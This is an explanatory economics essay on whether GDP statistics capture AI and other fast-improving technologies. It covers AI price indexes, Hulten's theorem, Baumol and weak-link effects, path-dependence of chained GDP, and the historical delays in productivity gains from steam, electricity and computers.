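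Byrne, Fernald and Reinsdorf (2016), in *Does the United States Have a Productivity Slowdown or a Measurement Problem?*, began with computers and other information technology. They replaced the official price indexes with ones that fell faster and recalculated productivity growth before and after 2004. The correction raised growth more in the earlier period, which made the slowdown in labour productivity slightly worse. It added less after 2004 because the United States had come to import much more of its hardware. An unrecorded improvement in an imported laptop makes both American purchases and American imports look too small, and these errors cancel out because GDP subtracts imports. For example, an error of 10% a year in domestically made products worth 2% of GDP would hide 0.2 points of growth. If the error rose to 15% but those products shrank to 1% of GDP, it would hide only 0.15 points.

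Their second test concerned free services. A person who plans a holiday with a search engine gets more out of an hour of leisure, but Byrne, Fernald and Reinsdorf argued that this gain belongs to the household and doesn't show that businesses are getting more from their workers and machines. They also judged such gains too small to make up for the slowdown in market productivity. They found that other possible errors, including those from globalisation and fracking, were also small.

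Syverson (2017), in *Challenges to Mismeasurement Explanations for the US Productivity Slowdown*, approached the question from the opposite end, by asking what else would have to be true. Had productivity kept its earlier pace, American output in 2015 would have been some $2.7 trillion higher, so this is the amount that the statistics would need to have missed. He tested the idea in four ways:

- Productivity slowed in dozens of countries, and the size of the slowdown had no relation to how much information technology a country produced or used.
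- The largest estimate then available of what consumers gained from the internet came to less than a third of the missing $2.7 trillion.
- If the missing output came from the industries that make and service digital technology, their true growth would have to have been several times the recorded rate.
- Employers might have been paying people to make things that they then gave away, in which case national income should exceed national output. It did, but the gap opened before the slowdown, and high profits accounted for it more than wages did.

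Later evidence has weakened the second test more than the others. In a 2019 survey by Brynjolfsson, Collis and Felix Eggers, the median respondent would have wanted about $17,500 to go without search engines for a year. Multiplied by the adult population, that amount alone exceeds the missing output. However, the answers were hypothetical, and they reflect the total value of search engines rather than the growth in that value after 2004, when many people already used them. The objection that these are gains in household time also still applies. They should probably count in a measure of how much better off people are, but there is little reason to include them when measuring how quickly production technology is advancing.

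The two sets of findings are compatible. Price statistics probably understate growth appreciably in most years, but the evidence that the understatement rose sharply after 2004 is weak. Comparing two periods is therefore safer than stating the level of technological progress, unless there is a specific reason to think the error changed between them.

### From electricity to AI output

AI could be such a reason, because it is improving quickly and official statistics don't identify it separately. In *Measuring AI's Direct Contribution to US GDP*, Highfill, Wasshausen and Prunchak of the Bureau of Economic Analysis explain that the American national accounts have no product category for AI alone. AI chips fall under semiconductors and AI models under software or research, and statisticians deflate each with a price index for the broader category. The three expect that measuring AI prices would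 for now require private data.

In *Measuring the AI Economy*, Korinek and McKelvey (2026) assembled such data for the United States. They convert the electricity that AI data centres use into hours of chip time, based on how much power each type of chip draws and how common each type is. They then multiply the hours by the cheapest contract price for renting each type of chip to estimate what all this computing would cost to rent. The table shows the result, with physical computing capacity given as the equivalent number of H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip.

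| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending on AI compute ($ billion) | 37 | 90 | 219 |
| Capacity (million H100 equivalents) | 1.1 | 3.4 | 10.7 |

Spending grew by about 144% a year, or by a factor of 2.45 in 2024. Capacity grew by a factor of 3.12, so the cost of a unit of computing fell by about a fifth. A statistical agency would find these figures plausible for a young industry. The extraordinary growth comes from the quality adjustment, which is the next step.

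Korinek and McKelvey assume that half of all computing goes to inference, which is running finished models for users, and half to training and research. Companies sell inference by the token, a fragment of text about the length of a short word. They track the cheapest model on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, at each of several performance levels and combine the levels into one price index. At constant performance, the price per token falls by about 97% a year, so a dollar buys 35 times as many tokens after twelve months. But newer models also write longer answers, and the length grows by a factor of about 2.2 a year. Dividing 35 by 2.2 gives 16, so the effective price of inference falls by 94% a year.

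For training there is no market price. Korinek and McKelvey instead use an estimate of algorithmic efficiency, according to which the computing needed to train a model of given performance falls by roughly two thirds a year. They describe this as a threefold gain, and their published totals imply a factor of about 2.83. The growth of output in 2024 then works out as

inference: 2.45 × 16 ≈ 39

training: 3.12 × 2.83 ≈ 8.8

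all AI output: (39 + 8.8) / 2 ≈ 24

The estimate for inference starts from spending growth because its price index already includes the benefit of cheaper chips, while the estimate for training starts from physical capacity because algorithmic efficiency doesn't include it. A 24-fold increase is growth of about 2,300%, and the figure for 2025 is almost the same.

The last line takes a plain average, which values both kinds of output at the previous year's prices. The American national accounts also value them at the current year's prices and take the geometric mean of the two results. Because the spending shares stay at one half, this is the square root of 39 × 8.8, or about 18.5. Using this method instead of the plain average therefore lowers calculated growth from about 2,300% to about 1,750%, even if the data are accurate.

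### Why most of the growth nets out of GDP

GDP counts final products, and businesses buy most AI as an input. Suppose a law firm sells $1,000 of advice and pays $50 of that to an AI company. GDP includes the $1,000 once, as $950 of value added by the firm and $50 by the AI company, ignoring other suppliers. If the AI becomes twice as good at the same price and the price index misses the improvement, statisticians record $50 of real AI services when they should record $100. This understates the AI company's real output by $50. It also understates the law firm's real input, which overstates the firm's real value added by the same $50. The two errors cancel, so real GDP still equals the real quantity of legal advice.

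If the better AI lets the firm advise more clients, the extra advice appears in GDP even if nobody adjusts the price of AI. An error in the price of an input shifts measured growth from one industry to another. It reduces measured total growth only if the price index for the final product also misses an improvement, such as better advice.

Some AI output does reach GDP directly. *Is Software Eating the World?*, a preliminary draft by Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues (2026), estimates that companies worldwide earned about $20 billion in 2025 from selling developers and businesses direct access to models, nearly all of it intermediate. Applications such as chatbots and coding assistants earned about $19 billion, partly from consumers, whose subscriptions count as final spending. The draft also notes that when a firm pays for cloud services to build a customised model that it will use for years,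 the accounts usually treat the payment as a current cost, although in substance it is investment. GDP then misses the investment, whatever happens to prices.

Training is another exception. National accounts treat research and development as investment, which is a final use, and Korinek and McKelvey treat training the same way. They put its value at $110 billion in 2025, or about a third of one per cent of American GDP. Free chatbots raise the same issue as Facebook, since consumers pay nothing and the accounts record no sale. The production-based estimate includes them because it counts computing whether or not a customer pays.

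To isolate AI activity, Korinek and McKelvey imagine all data centres and AI laboratories on an island that imports electricity and human labour and exports AI services. The island's GDP was about $250 billion in 2025, similar to the revenue of American passenger airlines, and grew by about 2,600% in real terms. This measures the industry's capacity, and most of it would disappear if the island and the mainland were counted as one economy.

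They also estimate an upper bound. If the quality improvements had passed directly into final output, real GDP growth would have been 2 percentage points higher in 2024 and 4 points higher in 2025. A rough calculation comes close to these numbers, using their spending figures and American GDP of about $28 trillion in 2023, $29 trillion in 2024 and $31 trillion in 2025. The result depends heavily on which year's prices are used, because the price of AI fell by 94% in a year. Valuing AI output at the previous year's prices adds about 3 points to growth in 2024 and 7 in 2025, while valuing it at the current year's prices adds only 0.3 and 0.7 points. Averaging the two results in the usual way gives about 1.6 and 3.8 points.

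The bound also assumes that output made with AI improves as much as the AI does. The law firm whose AI spending now buys 39 times as much would have to turn all of it into advice that clients value in proportion. Most firms are limited by other things, such as how quickly a partner can check a draft. Those points would be missing from official GDP only if the price indexes for legal advice and every other final product also left out the gains. Korinek and McKelvey accept the findings of Syverson and of Byrne, Fernald and Reinsdorf, and do not claim that errors in measuring AI noticeably affect headline growth today.

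They are concerned about later years. Better chips and free websites helped people do things, so people's limited time and attention limited the effect on the economy. AI might replace human labour instead, which would remove that limit and allow a much larger measurement error. The argument is plausible about the size of AI's contribution. It is less clear that the contribution would go unrecorded, because an AI system that replaces an accountant produces accounts, and statisticians already measure accountants' output, though not very well.

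### How fast AI prices are falling

If the quality adjustment is sound, the 24-fold increase is still a useful measure of AI, apart from its effect on GDP. Korinek and McKelvey base the adjustment on benchmark tests and acknowledge that the link between test scores and economic value is uncertain. People often use a powerful model for a simple task that an older one could have done. Conversable Economist adds that extra speed and power may be worth a lot up to some point and much less beyond it.

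The even split between inference and training is also an assumption, based on what people in the industry report. With 30% of spending on inference, the same calculation gives an 18-fold increase in total output, and with 70% it gives a 30-fold increase. The method also combines the cost of producing AI with the price at which companies sell it, which works only if profit margins stay constant. If competition reduced margins, the calculation counts the resulting fall in prices as additional output.

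The price index has the largest effect. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) measured the cost of running an entire benchmark test, which includes the cost of longer answers. From April 2024 to November 2025, the cost of reaching a given score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year among the models that offered the best value. Across all models, the decline was much slower. On a test of graduate-level science questions, the cost fell by a factor of 31 a year for the highest range of scores but only 1.7 for the lowest.

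Only part of this decline comes from technological progress in AI models. Gundlach and colleagues estimated that part by looking at open-weight models, which sell close to cost because any company can run them, and adjusting for the falling price of chips. They found that prices fell by a factor of about 3 a year. Researchers at Epoch AI, which collects data on AI, had found prices falling by factors of between 9 and 900 a year, depending on the task. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) attributes the difference to hardware, pricing, and developers spending more on training a model to make it cheaper to run, which moves some of the cost from inference to training.

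Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, built something closer to an official price index. He estimated each model's capability from its scores on 64 benchmarks, then regressed posted prices on capability for all the models on sale, not only the cheapest. From January 2025 to July 2026, the price per token at constant capability fell by about 40% a year, with a 95% interval from 10% to 59%. Bontadini and colleagues found a similar decline, 38.5% a year from March 2023 to March 2026, using 19 model releases. Their method is cruder because they divide each price by a capability score whose scale has no natural zero, so a score of 150 does not mean 20% more capability than a score of 125.

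Putting these rates into the calculation for 2024 gives very different results. The periods don't match exactly, so the table only shows how much the answer depends on the index. Training output grows by a factor of 8.8 in every row.

| What the price index holds constant | Price divided each year by | Inference output multiplied by | All AI output multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance level, using the cheapest model and allowing for longer answers | 16 | 39 | 24 |
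| Score on a benchmark, using the cost of the whole test | 5 to 10 | 12 to 25 | 11 to 17 |
| Estimated capability, using all models on sale | 1.4 to 2.4 | 3.4 to 6 | 6 to 7 |
| The individual model, followed from month to month | 1.07 | 2.6 | 6 |

The third row gives a range because Zhu handles errors in the capability scores in three ways and uses two sets of benchmarks to link older models to newer ones. Even the last two rows imply growth of around 500% a year, mostly because of the assumed gain in training. The claim that AI output is growing far faster than spending on it still holds, but growth of over 2,000% depends on using the fastest-falling price index.

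The bottom row uses the Bureau of Labor Statistics' method for software in the consumer price index. It shows AI prices falling by only 7% a year, for the same reason that the official index of processor prices went wrong. Companies seldom cut the price of an existing model. They launch a better one at a similar price, and an index that follows individual models misses the improvement. Half of the decline that Zhu measured occurred in February and September 2025, when models such as DeepSeek-R1 and the smaller versions of GPT-5 entered his data. His index fell by more than half between January and December 2025 but did not fall in the first seven months of 2026.

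When Zhu tracked only the cheapest model above a fixed level of capability, the price fell by 37% or 57% a year, depending on the level, so taking the cheapest model does not fully explain why Korinek and McKelvey found a much faster decline. What people buy may explain more of the difference. For 56 models with usage data from OpenRouter in 2025, Zhu found a fall of 86% a year, or 95% after giving more weight to the models that processed more tokens. That is close to the 97% in *Measuring the AI Economy*, but both figures rely on a single marketplace, whose customers may be unusually quick to switch to a cheaper model.

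Zhu's estimate also depends on which tests are included. Ten benchmarks link the older models to the newer ones, and six of them worked differently for models released in different years, as would happen if some developers had trained on the test questions. Leaving out those six hardly changed the ranking of models, but it changed the estimated gaps between them and reduced the estimated annual price decline to around 30%. A price index depends on the size of those gaps, so a stable ranking is not enough to establish how fast prices are falling.

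Buyers care most about the price of a completed task, which depends on how many tokens a model uses as well as the price of each token. In another study, Epoch AI estimated that the price per task has fallen about thirteenfold a year since 2023, based on the cheapest way to reach each level of performance. Zhu, using his own method, could not tell whether the quality-adjusted price per task had risen or fallen. He had only one measurement of each model's token use, from the summer of 2026, and his data covered only 14 of the 87 models behind Epoch AI's result. Meanwhile, the cost of running the most capable models has been rising, by a factor of 3 to 18 a year according to Gundlach and colleagues, because those models are larger and reason at greater length. A firm that always uses the best model can therefore pay more per task each year, even as the price of matching the previous year's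 performance falls sharply.

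## Weighing fast-improving and newly invented products in total output

Even if price indexes fully captured every improvement, real GDP growth would still be an average weighted by spending shares. A technology can advance quickly without raising that average much, because people may spend little on it to begin with, and less as it gets cheaper. They may also shift their spending to new products that improve more slowly.

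### How much a small sector can add

Hulten's theorem, which the economist Charles Hulten published in 1978, states that a sector adds to the economy's TFP growth its own TFP growth multiplied by its sales as a share of GDP. A sector with sales of 0.5% of GDP and TFP growth of 50% a year therefore adds about 0.25 percentage points. To add a full percentage point, it would need TFP growth of about 200% a year, or sales four times as large.

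A sector's weight is based on its sales because a more productive sector saves on everything it uses, including materials from other sectors. If steelmakers become 1% more productive, they can make the same steel with 1% less labour, capital, ore and coal. Those savings are worth 1% of their sales, and the rest of the economy can use the freed resources.

The theorem assumes competitive markets and is exact only for small changes, so it is only approximate for a 50% improvement. If customers want no more of the product than before, the sector delivers the same output with a third fewer inputs, a gain of 0.17% of GDP. The gain can exceed 0.25% only if customers shift a lot of spending to the sector.

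### Acemoglu's estimate for AI

In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu applied Hulten's theorem to tasks instead of sectors. The gain in TFP is then the share of the economy's tasks that AI takes over or assists, multiplied by the average saving in cost on those tasks. He used four inputs for the United States over ten years:

- AI could affect about 19.9% of tasks, weighted by their importance in the economy.
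- Firms would find it profitable to use AI in 23% of those within ten years, a figure from a study of computer vision.
- AI would save 27% of labour costs on an affected task, the average from two experiments, one on writing and one on customer service.
- Labour makes up 53.5% of the cost of such tasks.

The first two give the share of tasks affected, and the last two the saving on each:

0.199 × 0.23 ≈ 0.046

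0.27 × 0.535 ≈ 0.144

0.046 × 0.144 ≈ 0.0066

TFP would therefore be about 0.66% higher after ten years, or less than 0.07 percentage points a year. Acemoglu lowered the figure to about 0.53% because the experiments covered easy-to-learn tasks with a clear measure of success, and he expected smaller savings on harder tasks.

Most of the objections concern the inputs. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel kept the formula but read the evidence differently and got about 0.7 points a year, ten times as much. Getting close to that doesn't require extreme assumptions. If AI affects 40% of tasks, half of them profitably, and saves half the labour cost, the gain is 5.4% over the decade. The 27% saving comes from people working with early chatbots, so it is a weak guide to systems that complete a task on their own. The 23% figure is weaker still, because installing cameras and training a vision model for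 one bakery has little in common with subscribing to a general-purpose language model.

A second objection is that the formula covers only cheaper ways of doing existing tasks. The estimate therefore leaves out new products and faster research, which Acemoglu thought unlikely to matter much within ten years. His method is still useful because anyone who predicts a much larger effect on TFP from cheaper tasks has to say which of the four numbers is wrong, and by how much.

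### Baumol's effect

Hulten's weights change over time. In the 1960s the economist William Baumol pointed out that a string quartet takes as many musicians and minutes to play as it did when the composer wrote it. Musicians' pay has to rise with pay elsewhere, or they would leave for other jobs, so concerts become more expensive relative to manufactured goods. If people keep going to concerts anyway, a growing share of spending goes to the sector that does not improve.

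How far spending shares move depends on the elasticity of substitution, the percentage change in the relative quantities people buy when relative prices change by 1%. In Jones's economy of computers and oranges, consumers always spent half their income on each, which implies an elasticity of one. If the elasticity is 0.5 instead, and productivity grows by 10% a year in computers and not at all in oranges, the relative price of computers falls by about 10% a year but their relative quantity rises by only 5%. Spending on computers therefore falls by 5% a year relative to spending on oranges, and computers' share of spending drops from a half to a third after 14 years and to a fifth after 28. Total growth falls from 5% to 3.3% and then to 2%, even though productivity in computers still grows by 10% a year.

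The fast sector can even accelerate without adding more to total growth. If its growth doubles from 10% to 20% a year while its share halves from 20% to 10%, it contributes 2 percentage points both before and after. With an elasticity above one, customers buy so much more of the cheaper product that its share rises and total growth speeds up.

In *Baumol's Diseases* (2008), Nordhaus tested Baumol's ideas on American industries from 1948 to 2001. Industries with slow productivity growth had rising relative prices, as Baumol predicted, and their real output fell relative to that of other industries. To measure the effect on overall productivity growth, one can hold each industry's productivity growth constant and change only its weight in the total. Nordhaus found that the shift towards slow-improving industries had lowered overall productivity growth. Part of any slowdown over those decades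 therefore came from the changing mix of industries and would have happened even if no industry had become less inventive.

Computing is the most familiar case. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) quotes Jones's remark that a desktop computer is about 100 million times as powerful as the best computers of the early 1970s. People have not become 100 million times more productive, and the American economy has kept growing at around 2% a year.

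### Weak links

The same logic applies inside a firm, where work consists of many tasks that depend on one another. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, build a model of the whole economy from such tasks. A machine and a worker can replace each other within a task, but the tasks are poor substitutes for one another, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.3. A task that improves slowly is therefore a weak link that limits what the others can achieve. The standard illustration is the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in 1986 because of a faulty rubber seal.

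Suppose AI made some group of tasks infinitely productive and left the rest unchanged. If the group accounts for a share s of GDP and the elasticity of substitution is σ, output rises by a factor of

(1 / (1 − s)) ^ (σ / (1 − σ))

Software is about 2% of American GDP. An unlimited supply of it would raise GDP by about 0.9% if the elasticity of substitution (σ) is 0.3, and by 2% if σ is 0.5. If AI could do an unlimited amount of half the work that people do, worth about a third of GDP, the gain would be 19% with σ at 0.3 and 50% with σ at 0.5. With σ at 0.75, output would more than triple, and as σ approaches one the gain becomes infinite. Hulten's theorem can't be used here because it multiplies an improvement by its share of GDP, and an infinite improvement multiplied by any share is infinite.

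Much depends on σ. Recent estimates of how easily firms substitute capital for labour lie between 0.3 and 0.7. Jones and Tonetti treat these as an upper limit on σ, because firms replace workers with machines partly by changing which tasks they automate. They also cite the share of business income that goes to the owners of computers, which rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% in the dot-com boom of the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0%. Since computing power increased enormously, this fall is what we would expect if σ is below one. The earlier rise shows that a technology's weight in total output can grow for some years before it shrinks.

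### What the weak-link model finds in the past

Jones and Tonetti ask how much of American TFP growth since 1950 came from automation. In their model, a firm hands a task to a machine at the moment when the machine becomes as cheap as the worker. The switch itself therefore saves nothing. The gain comes afterwards, because the task now improves at the pace of machines rather than people. This gives

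TFP growth = baseline + (capital's income share) × (machines' growth − people's growth)

where the last two terms are growth rates of productivity on a given task, and the baseline combines people's own improvement with all other sources.

To separate the parts, they need to know how quickly firms automate. They estimate that machines did about a third of tasks in American business in 1950 and 81% in 2023, which means firms automated around 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year. Concentrating the same workforce on fewer tasks raises output per worker, and with σ at 0.3 this effect adds 1.7 / (1 − 0.3) ≈ 2.4% a year. Labour productivity including this effect grew by 2.3% a year, which leaves a baseline of about −0.1%. With capital's share at 0.35, machines must then have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people to account for TFP growth of 1.2%.

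They then consider what would have happened if firms had automated no new tasks after 1950 but machines had kept improving at the tasks they already did. At least 87% of TFP growth up to 2023 would have disappeared. Improving machines on a fixed set of tasks would have run into the same limit as unlimited software. In this account, growth was steady because automating new tasks offset the decline in machines' share of income that their falling cost would otherwise have caused.

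The measure of automation is the weakest part of the analysis. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to list the essential tasks in each industry and estimate how far machines had taken them over in each decade. If the true rate of automation was half of what ChatGPT reported, the minimum lead of machines over people falls from 3.6 points a year to 0.1, and the paper's explanation of past growth mostly fails. The estimate of automation's share of past growth has also changed with the assumptions. It was 134% in January 2026, when the paper used an elasticity of 0.5, while Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), a summary of a talk that Jones and Tonetti gave in February, puts it at around half. It seems safe to say that automation mattered a lot, but the percentage is not yet worth quoting without its assumptions.

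### How slowly growth accelerates

To project the future, Jones and Tonetti add research to the model. Research also consists of tasks, so automation produces more ideas, and more ideas lead to further automation. They run the model under two scenarios. The first continues the historical pattern of American business. In the second, machines across the whole economy improve as fast as they did in the computer industry, where they improved 9.5 percentage points a year faster than people.

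If the historical pattern continues, growth rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is 13% above its old trend. For 75 years, the results are almost the same whether machines eventually take over every task or people keep 3% of them forever. In the version based on computers, growth is above 6% by 2030 and close to 10% by 2040, and income becomes infinite shortly before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. Newer simulations in the slides for *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones 2026) show slightly faster growth, reaching 3.0% in the first case and 13.0% in the second over the years the slides highlight.

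Comparing two drafts shows which results depend on the choice of elasticity. The table covers the middle-case runs based on past patterns, where people's share of tasks approaches zero but never reaches it.

| | January 2026 draft | March 2026 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Elasticity of substitution between tasks | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Income per person in 2060, compared with trend | 19% higher | 13% higher |
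| Growth in the very long run | Explodes | Settles at about 19% a year |

The long-run outcome changed completely because the model is close to the dividing line between steady and explosive growth, but the forecast for 2060 hardly changed. In the January draft, Jones and Tonetti calculated that similarly self-reinforcing growth, starting from 1.4% a year, would take 178 years to explode.

Jones explains the delay by noting that people still have to decide which calculations a computer should do and which hypotheses to test. Growth speeds up only after automation has removed the vast majority of weak links. Until then, machines can take over tasks at an increasing rate with little visible effect on GDP.

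Critics mostly accept this logic but dispute the pace. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) attributes much of the disagreement between economists and AI researchers to their different views of weak links. *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (Bayesian Investor, 2026) predicts that robots will match people at general physical work by around 2030 and that growth will reach at least 30% a year by 2040. On this view, the elasticity stops mattering once the remaining weak links no longer involve human labour, and the historical data don't show the change because they end between 2017 and 2023.

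That is a fair criticism of any forecast based on a 70-year average. But the whole argument depends on the prediction about robots, and the evidence offered for that prediction is mainly that AI has improved quickly on cognitive tests. A list of tasks that AI can do is also less informative than it looks, because growth in a weak-link economy depends on the tasks AI can't do.

### New products that slow measured growth

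Jones and Tonetti work with a fixed list of tasks. In *GDP and prosperity across technology paths*, the economist Philip Trammell (2026) lets the list of products grow, and argues that new products can lower GDP growth even when they make everyone better off and statisticians measure them perfectly. In his example, an economy at first produces only food, and real GDP grows by 5% a year because food output does. Then someone invents the string quartet. Once there are a reasonable number of concerts, their quantity grows by 1% a year. Real GDP growth is now a weighted average of 5% and 1%, so it falls below 5%, even though food output is growing as fast as before and people also have music.

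In this economy, each additional unit of a product benefits people less than the one before. With simple numbers in Trammell's formula, the usefulness of each product is 1 − 1/(c + 1), where c is the quantity consumed. Usefulness rises quickly at first and never exceeds one. Spending on each product is proportional to c/(c + 1)². When people consume one unit of food and one of music, they spend equally on both, and growth is 3%. After about 47 years, food has increased tenfold and music by a factor of 1.6. Food then takes only 26% of spending, and growth has fallen to 2% and continues to fall towards 1%.

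A stranger result follows if the quartets later disband. The table gives real GDP at each stage, calculated by updating the weights continuously.

| | Food | Quartets | Real GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Quartets arrive | 1 | 1 | 3.5 |
| 47 years later | 10 | 1.6 | 12 |
| Quartets disband | 10 | 0 | 0.84 |
| Same 47 years without quartets | 10 | 0 | 10 |

The last two rows describe the same economy, with ten units of food and nothing else. Yet real GDP is 10 by one route and 0.84 by the other, which is less than at the start, when there was a tenth as much food. Economists call this path-dependence. It arises because the quartets arrive when food is scarce and takes much of people's spending, and they leave when food is cheap and music takes most of it. The same concerts therefore count for more on the way out than on the way in. (The jump to 3.5 assumes that statisticians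 capture the full benefit of the first concerts, which Hausman's method for mobile phones was meant to do.)

Path-dependence disappears if everyone has the same tastes and divides their spending in the same proportions however rich they are. Real consumption then tracks a consistent measure of what people want. In practice the condition fails, because rich people spend a smaller share of their money on basic food than poor people do. The table exaggerates the problem, since real economies rarely lose three quarters of their spending overnight. Still, it shows that real GDP depends on the path an economy took as well as on what it can produce.

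New products don't necessarily improve more slowly than old ones. Semiconductors, for example, are fairly new and have improved far faster than musical performance. But Trammell gives two reasons why new products could still slow growth. Researchers have to divide their efforts among more products, so each may improve more slowly. And where producers learn by making things, a new product may start slowly because they have made so little of it. Neither reason shows that new products have actually slowed growth, and Trammell gives examples but doesn't estimate the size of the effect.

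This argument closely resembles Baumol's, because in both, spending shifts towards whatever is growing slowly. Once machines can do everything, Baumol's effect weakens because the old slow sectors speed up too. Invention, however, can keep supplying new slow-growing products indefinitely.

### Prosperity and technology

Trammell accepts that GDP tracks prosperity, or how well off people are, well in three kinds of comparison. At any given time, countries with higher GDP are usually better places to live. Within a country, years with higher GDP are usually better than nearby years with lower GDP, and later decades with higher GDP are better than earlier ones with lower GDP. But he argues that these correlations are little evidence about whether GDP tracks prosperity in a fourth comparison, between two possible futures with different inventions.

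He illustrates this with an economy in which the first product grows at 5% a year, the second at 5/2%, the third at 5/3%, and so on. With n products, long-run growth is 5/n%, so the futures with the most inventions have the slowest growth and the happiest people. All three ordinary correlations between GDP and welfare still hold: richer countries can afford more of everything, a bad harvest lowers both GDP and welfare, and both rise over the centuries. A century of data in which GDP and welfare rose together therefore cannot show which of two futures would be better.

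Anson Ho, recommending Trammell's essay, concluded that technology could in principle accelerate by many orders of magnitude with hardly any change in real GDP growth. The example with food and quartets does not show that, because food production improves at the same rate throughout and the only other technological change is one invention.

In another of Trammell's examples, products become free one after another in a fixed order. Each gets easier to make until, on a set date, it is free and unlimited. People then stop spending on it and buy products that are not yet free, much as anyone can read *The Canterbury Tales* online for nothing but still pays for new novels. If i is the time left before a product becomes free, its weight in total spending is −4i·ln(i), and its quantity grows at the rate −1/(i·ln(i)). Multiplying the two gives 4 for every product on which people still spend money,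 so the spending-weighted average, which is real GDP growth, stays constant even though progress in each product accelerates without limit.

Whether technology as a whole accelerates in this example depends on how acceleration is defined, because each product's productivity explodes but products become free one after another at an even pace. If the whole process ran twice as fast, every growth rate would double, including that of real GDP. GDP growth stays constant through a general acceleration only if the mix of products shifts at the same time towards ones that improve more slowly. AI might cause such a shift by inventing many new things at once, but that is a further assumption and doesn't follow from how GDP works.

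Trammell does not expect growth to stay flat. He sees about a one in three chance that something in fixed supply, such as natural beaches or the human touch, holds growth below ten times its present rate. If machines automate everything, his central guess is that growth rises by six or seven orders of magnitude, with about a one in four chance that it peaks at less than ten times today's rate. Together, these estimates imply a median peak of roughly ten times today's rate, which would still be the fastest sustained growth in history.

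### Would real GDP look smooth through a sudden jump?

John Wentworth, an AI safety researcher, made the related argument in *What Do GDP Growth Curves Really Mean?* (2021) that the GDP curve would look smooth even after a huge jump in AI, because statisticians would calculate it with prices from after the jump. Whatever AI had made abundant would by then be cheap and count for little, so most of the total would come from things AI had not touched, such as paintings by old masters. Wentworth was responding to some forecasters who take the smooth curve of past GDP as evidence that AI will also change the economy smoothly.

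That would be true of a series that values every year at today's prices. Official US series are chained indexes, which update the prices every year, so a product still has its old weight in the year its output surges. The table shows the change in real GDP when a product's output rises a thousandfold and its share of spending falls from 10% to 5%, with everything else constant.

| Method | Real GDP multiplied by |
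|---|---|
| Prices from before the jump | 101 |
| Prices from after the jump | 1.05 |
| Official method, if the jump takes one year | 10 |
| Official method, if it takes ten years | 1.74 |

The second row is the case Wentworth describes. A jump within a single year would be obvious in the official figures, and even spread over ten years it would add 5.7 percentage points to annual growth.

His conclusion still holds for products that start small. If the product had 0.1% of spending at first and 0.05% at the end, a thousandfold increase spread over ten years would raise real GDP by only about 0.6% in total. Smooth GDP growth in the past is therefore weak evidence that individual technologies improved smoothly, since many could have improved suddenly while they accounted for very little spending. It is better evidence that no technology with a large share of spending has improved suddenly.

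Returning to fixed old prices would give far too much weight to products that have become cheap. Chained indexes avoid this problem but are path-dependent, meaning that the growth they measure between two dates depends on how prices and quantities moved in between.

Measured GDP can grow at a constant rate without steady exponential progress in the underlying technologies, as a model by the economist Ryo Horii shows. As a simple illustration, suppose each product improves by 4% a year when new, then more and more slowly until it barely improves. If people keep moving their spending to newer products, so that the average age of what they buy stays the same, the spending-weighted average of the growth rates also stays the same. A century of 2% growth could therefore come from technologies that each level off or from technologies that each accelerate.

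## Allowing for the delay between invention and measured productivity

Firms that adopt a new technology can spend years learning to use it and reorganizing their work around it before they produce more. During those years, flat productivity figures don't show whether the gains are delayed or will never come.

Robert Solow remarked in 1987 that "you can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics". Economists call this mismatch the Solow paradox. The usual reply is that steam and electricity were also slow to raise productivity, and economic historians have dated and measured both delays.

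### Steam, electricity and computers

James Watt patented his improved steam engine in 1769, but steam's contribution to British labour productivity growth peaked about a hundred years after his invention, according to the economic historian Nicholas Crafts (2004). An earlier version of his paper, *Steam as a General Purpose Technology* (2003), estimates that contribution for each period up to 1910. The peak was 0.38 percentage points a year, between 1850 and 1870. Railways, which ran on steam, added 0.26 points. In mines and factories, steam power per worker grew by 5.2% a year, and multiplying this by the engines' 1.2% share of national income gives about 0.06 points. Cheaper steam power saved resources worth another 0.06 points.

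Much of the delay came from the limits of early steam engines. Watt's engines ran at low pressure and burned a lot of coal, so water power stayed cheaper for many users. In a typical Lancashire cotton mill, one steam horsepower cost about £20 a year in both 1800 and 1830. Better boilers then allowed higher pressures, and by 1870 the cost had fallen to £8. The engines that raised productivity in the 1850s were far better than the one Watt patented, so the low productivity growth of the 1820s accurately reflected what steam power could do at the time.

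The factory was the obstacle to the spread of electric motors. According to David (1990), motors made up less than 5% of the capacity for driving machinery in American factories in 1899, and they took about two more decades to reach half. Devine (1983) calculated that their share was about 78% by 1929, 45 years after the first factory used one.

David and Wright (2003), in *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges*, explain why factory owners waited to electrify. In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned heavy shafts and belts, and the machines stood wherever the shafts could reach them. Replacing such a plant didn't pay while it still worked, so many owners just added electric motors to turn sections of the old shafting, which saved little. The large gains came when firms built new plants in which every machine had its own motor. They could then use light, single-storey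 buildings, place machines in the order of the work, and stop one section without stopping the rest. TFP in American manufacturing grew by less than 1% a year for about three decades, then by more than 5% a year between 1919 and 1929.

In *The Solow Productivity Paradox in Historical Perspective* (2001), Crafts applied similar accounting to electricity and to information and communications technology (ICT), which covers computers, software and telecoms equipment. The table combines results from his two papers. The figure for 1899–1919 follows from his estimates for 1899–1929 and 1919–1929.

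| Technology | Period | Contribution to annual growth (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Steam, Britain | 1760–1800 | 0.01 |
| | 1800–1830 | 0.02 |
| | 1830–1850 | 0.20 |
| | 1850–1870 | 0.38 |
| | 1870–1910 | 0.21 |
| Electricity, United States | 1899–1919 | 0.35 |
| | 1919–1929 | 0.98 |
| ICT, United States | 1974–1990 | 0.68 |
| | 1991–1995 | 0.87 |
| | 1996–2001 | 1.79 |

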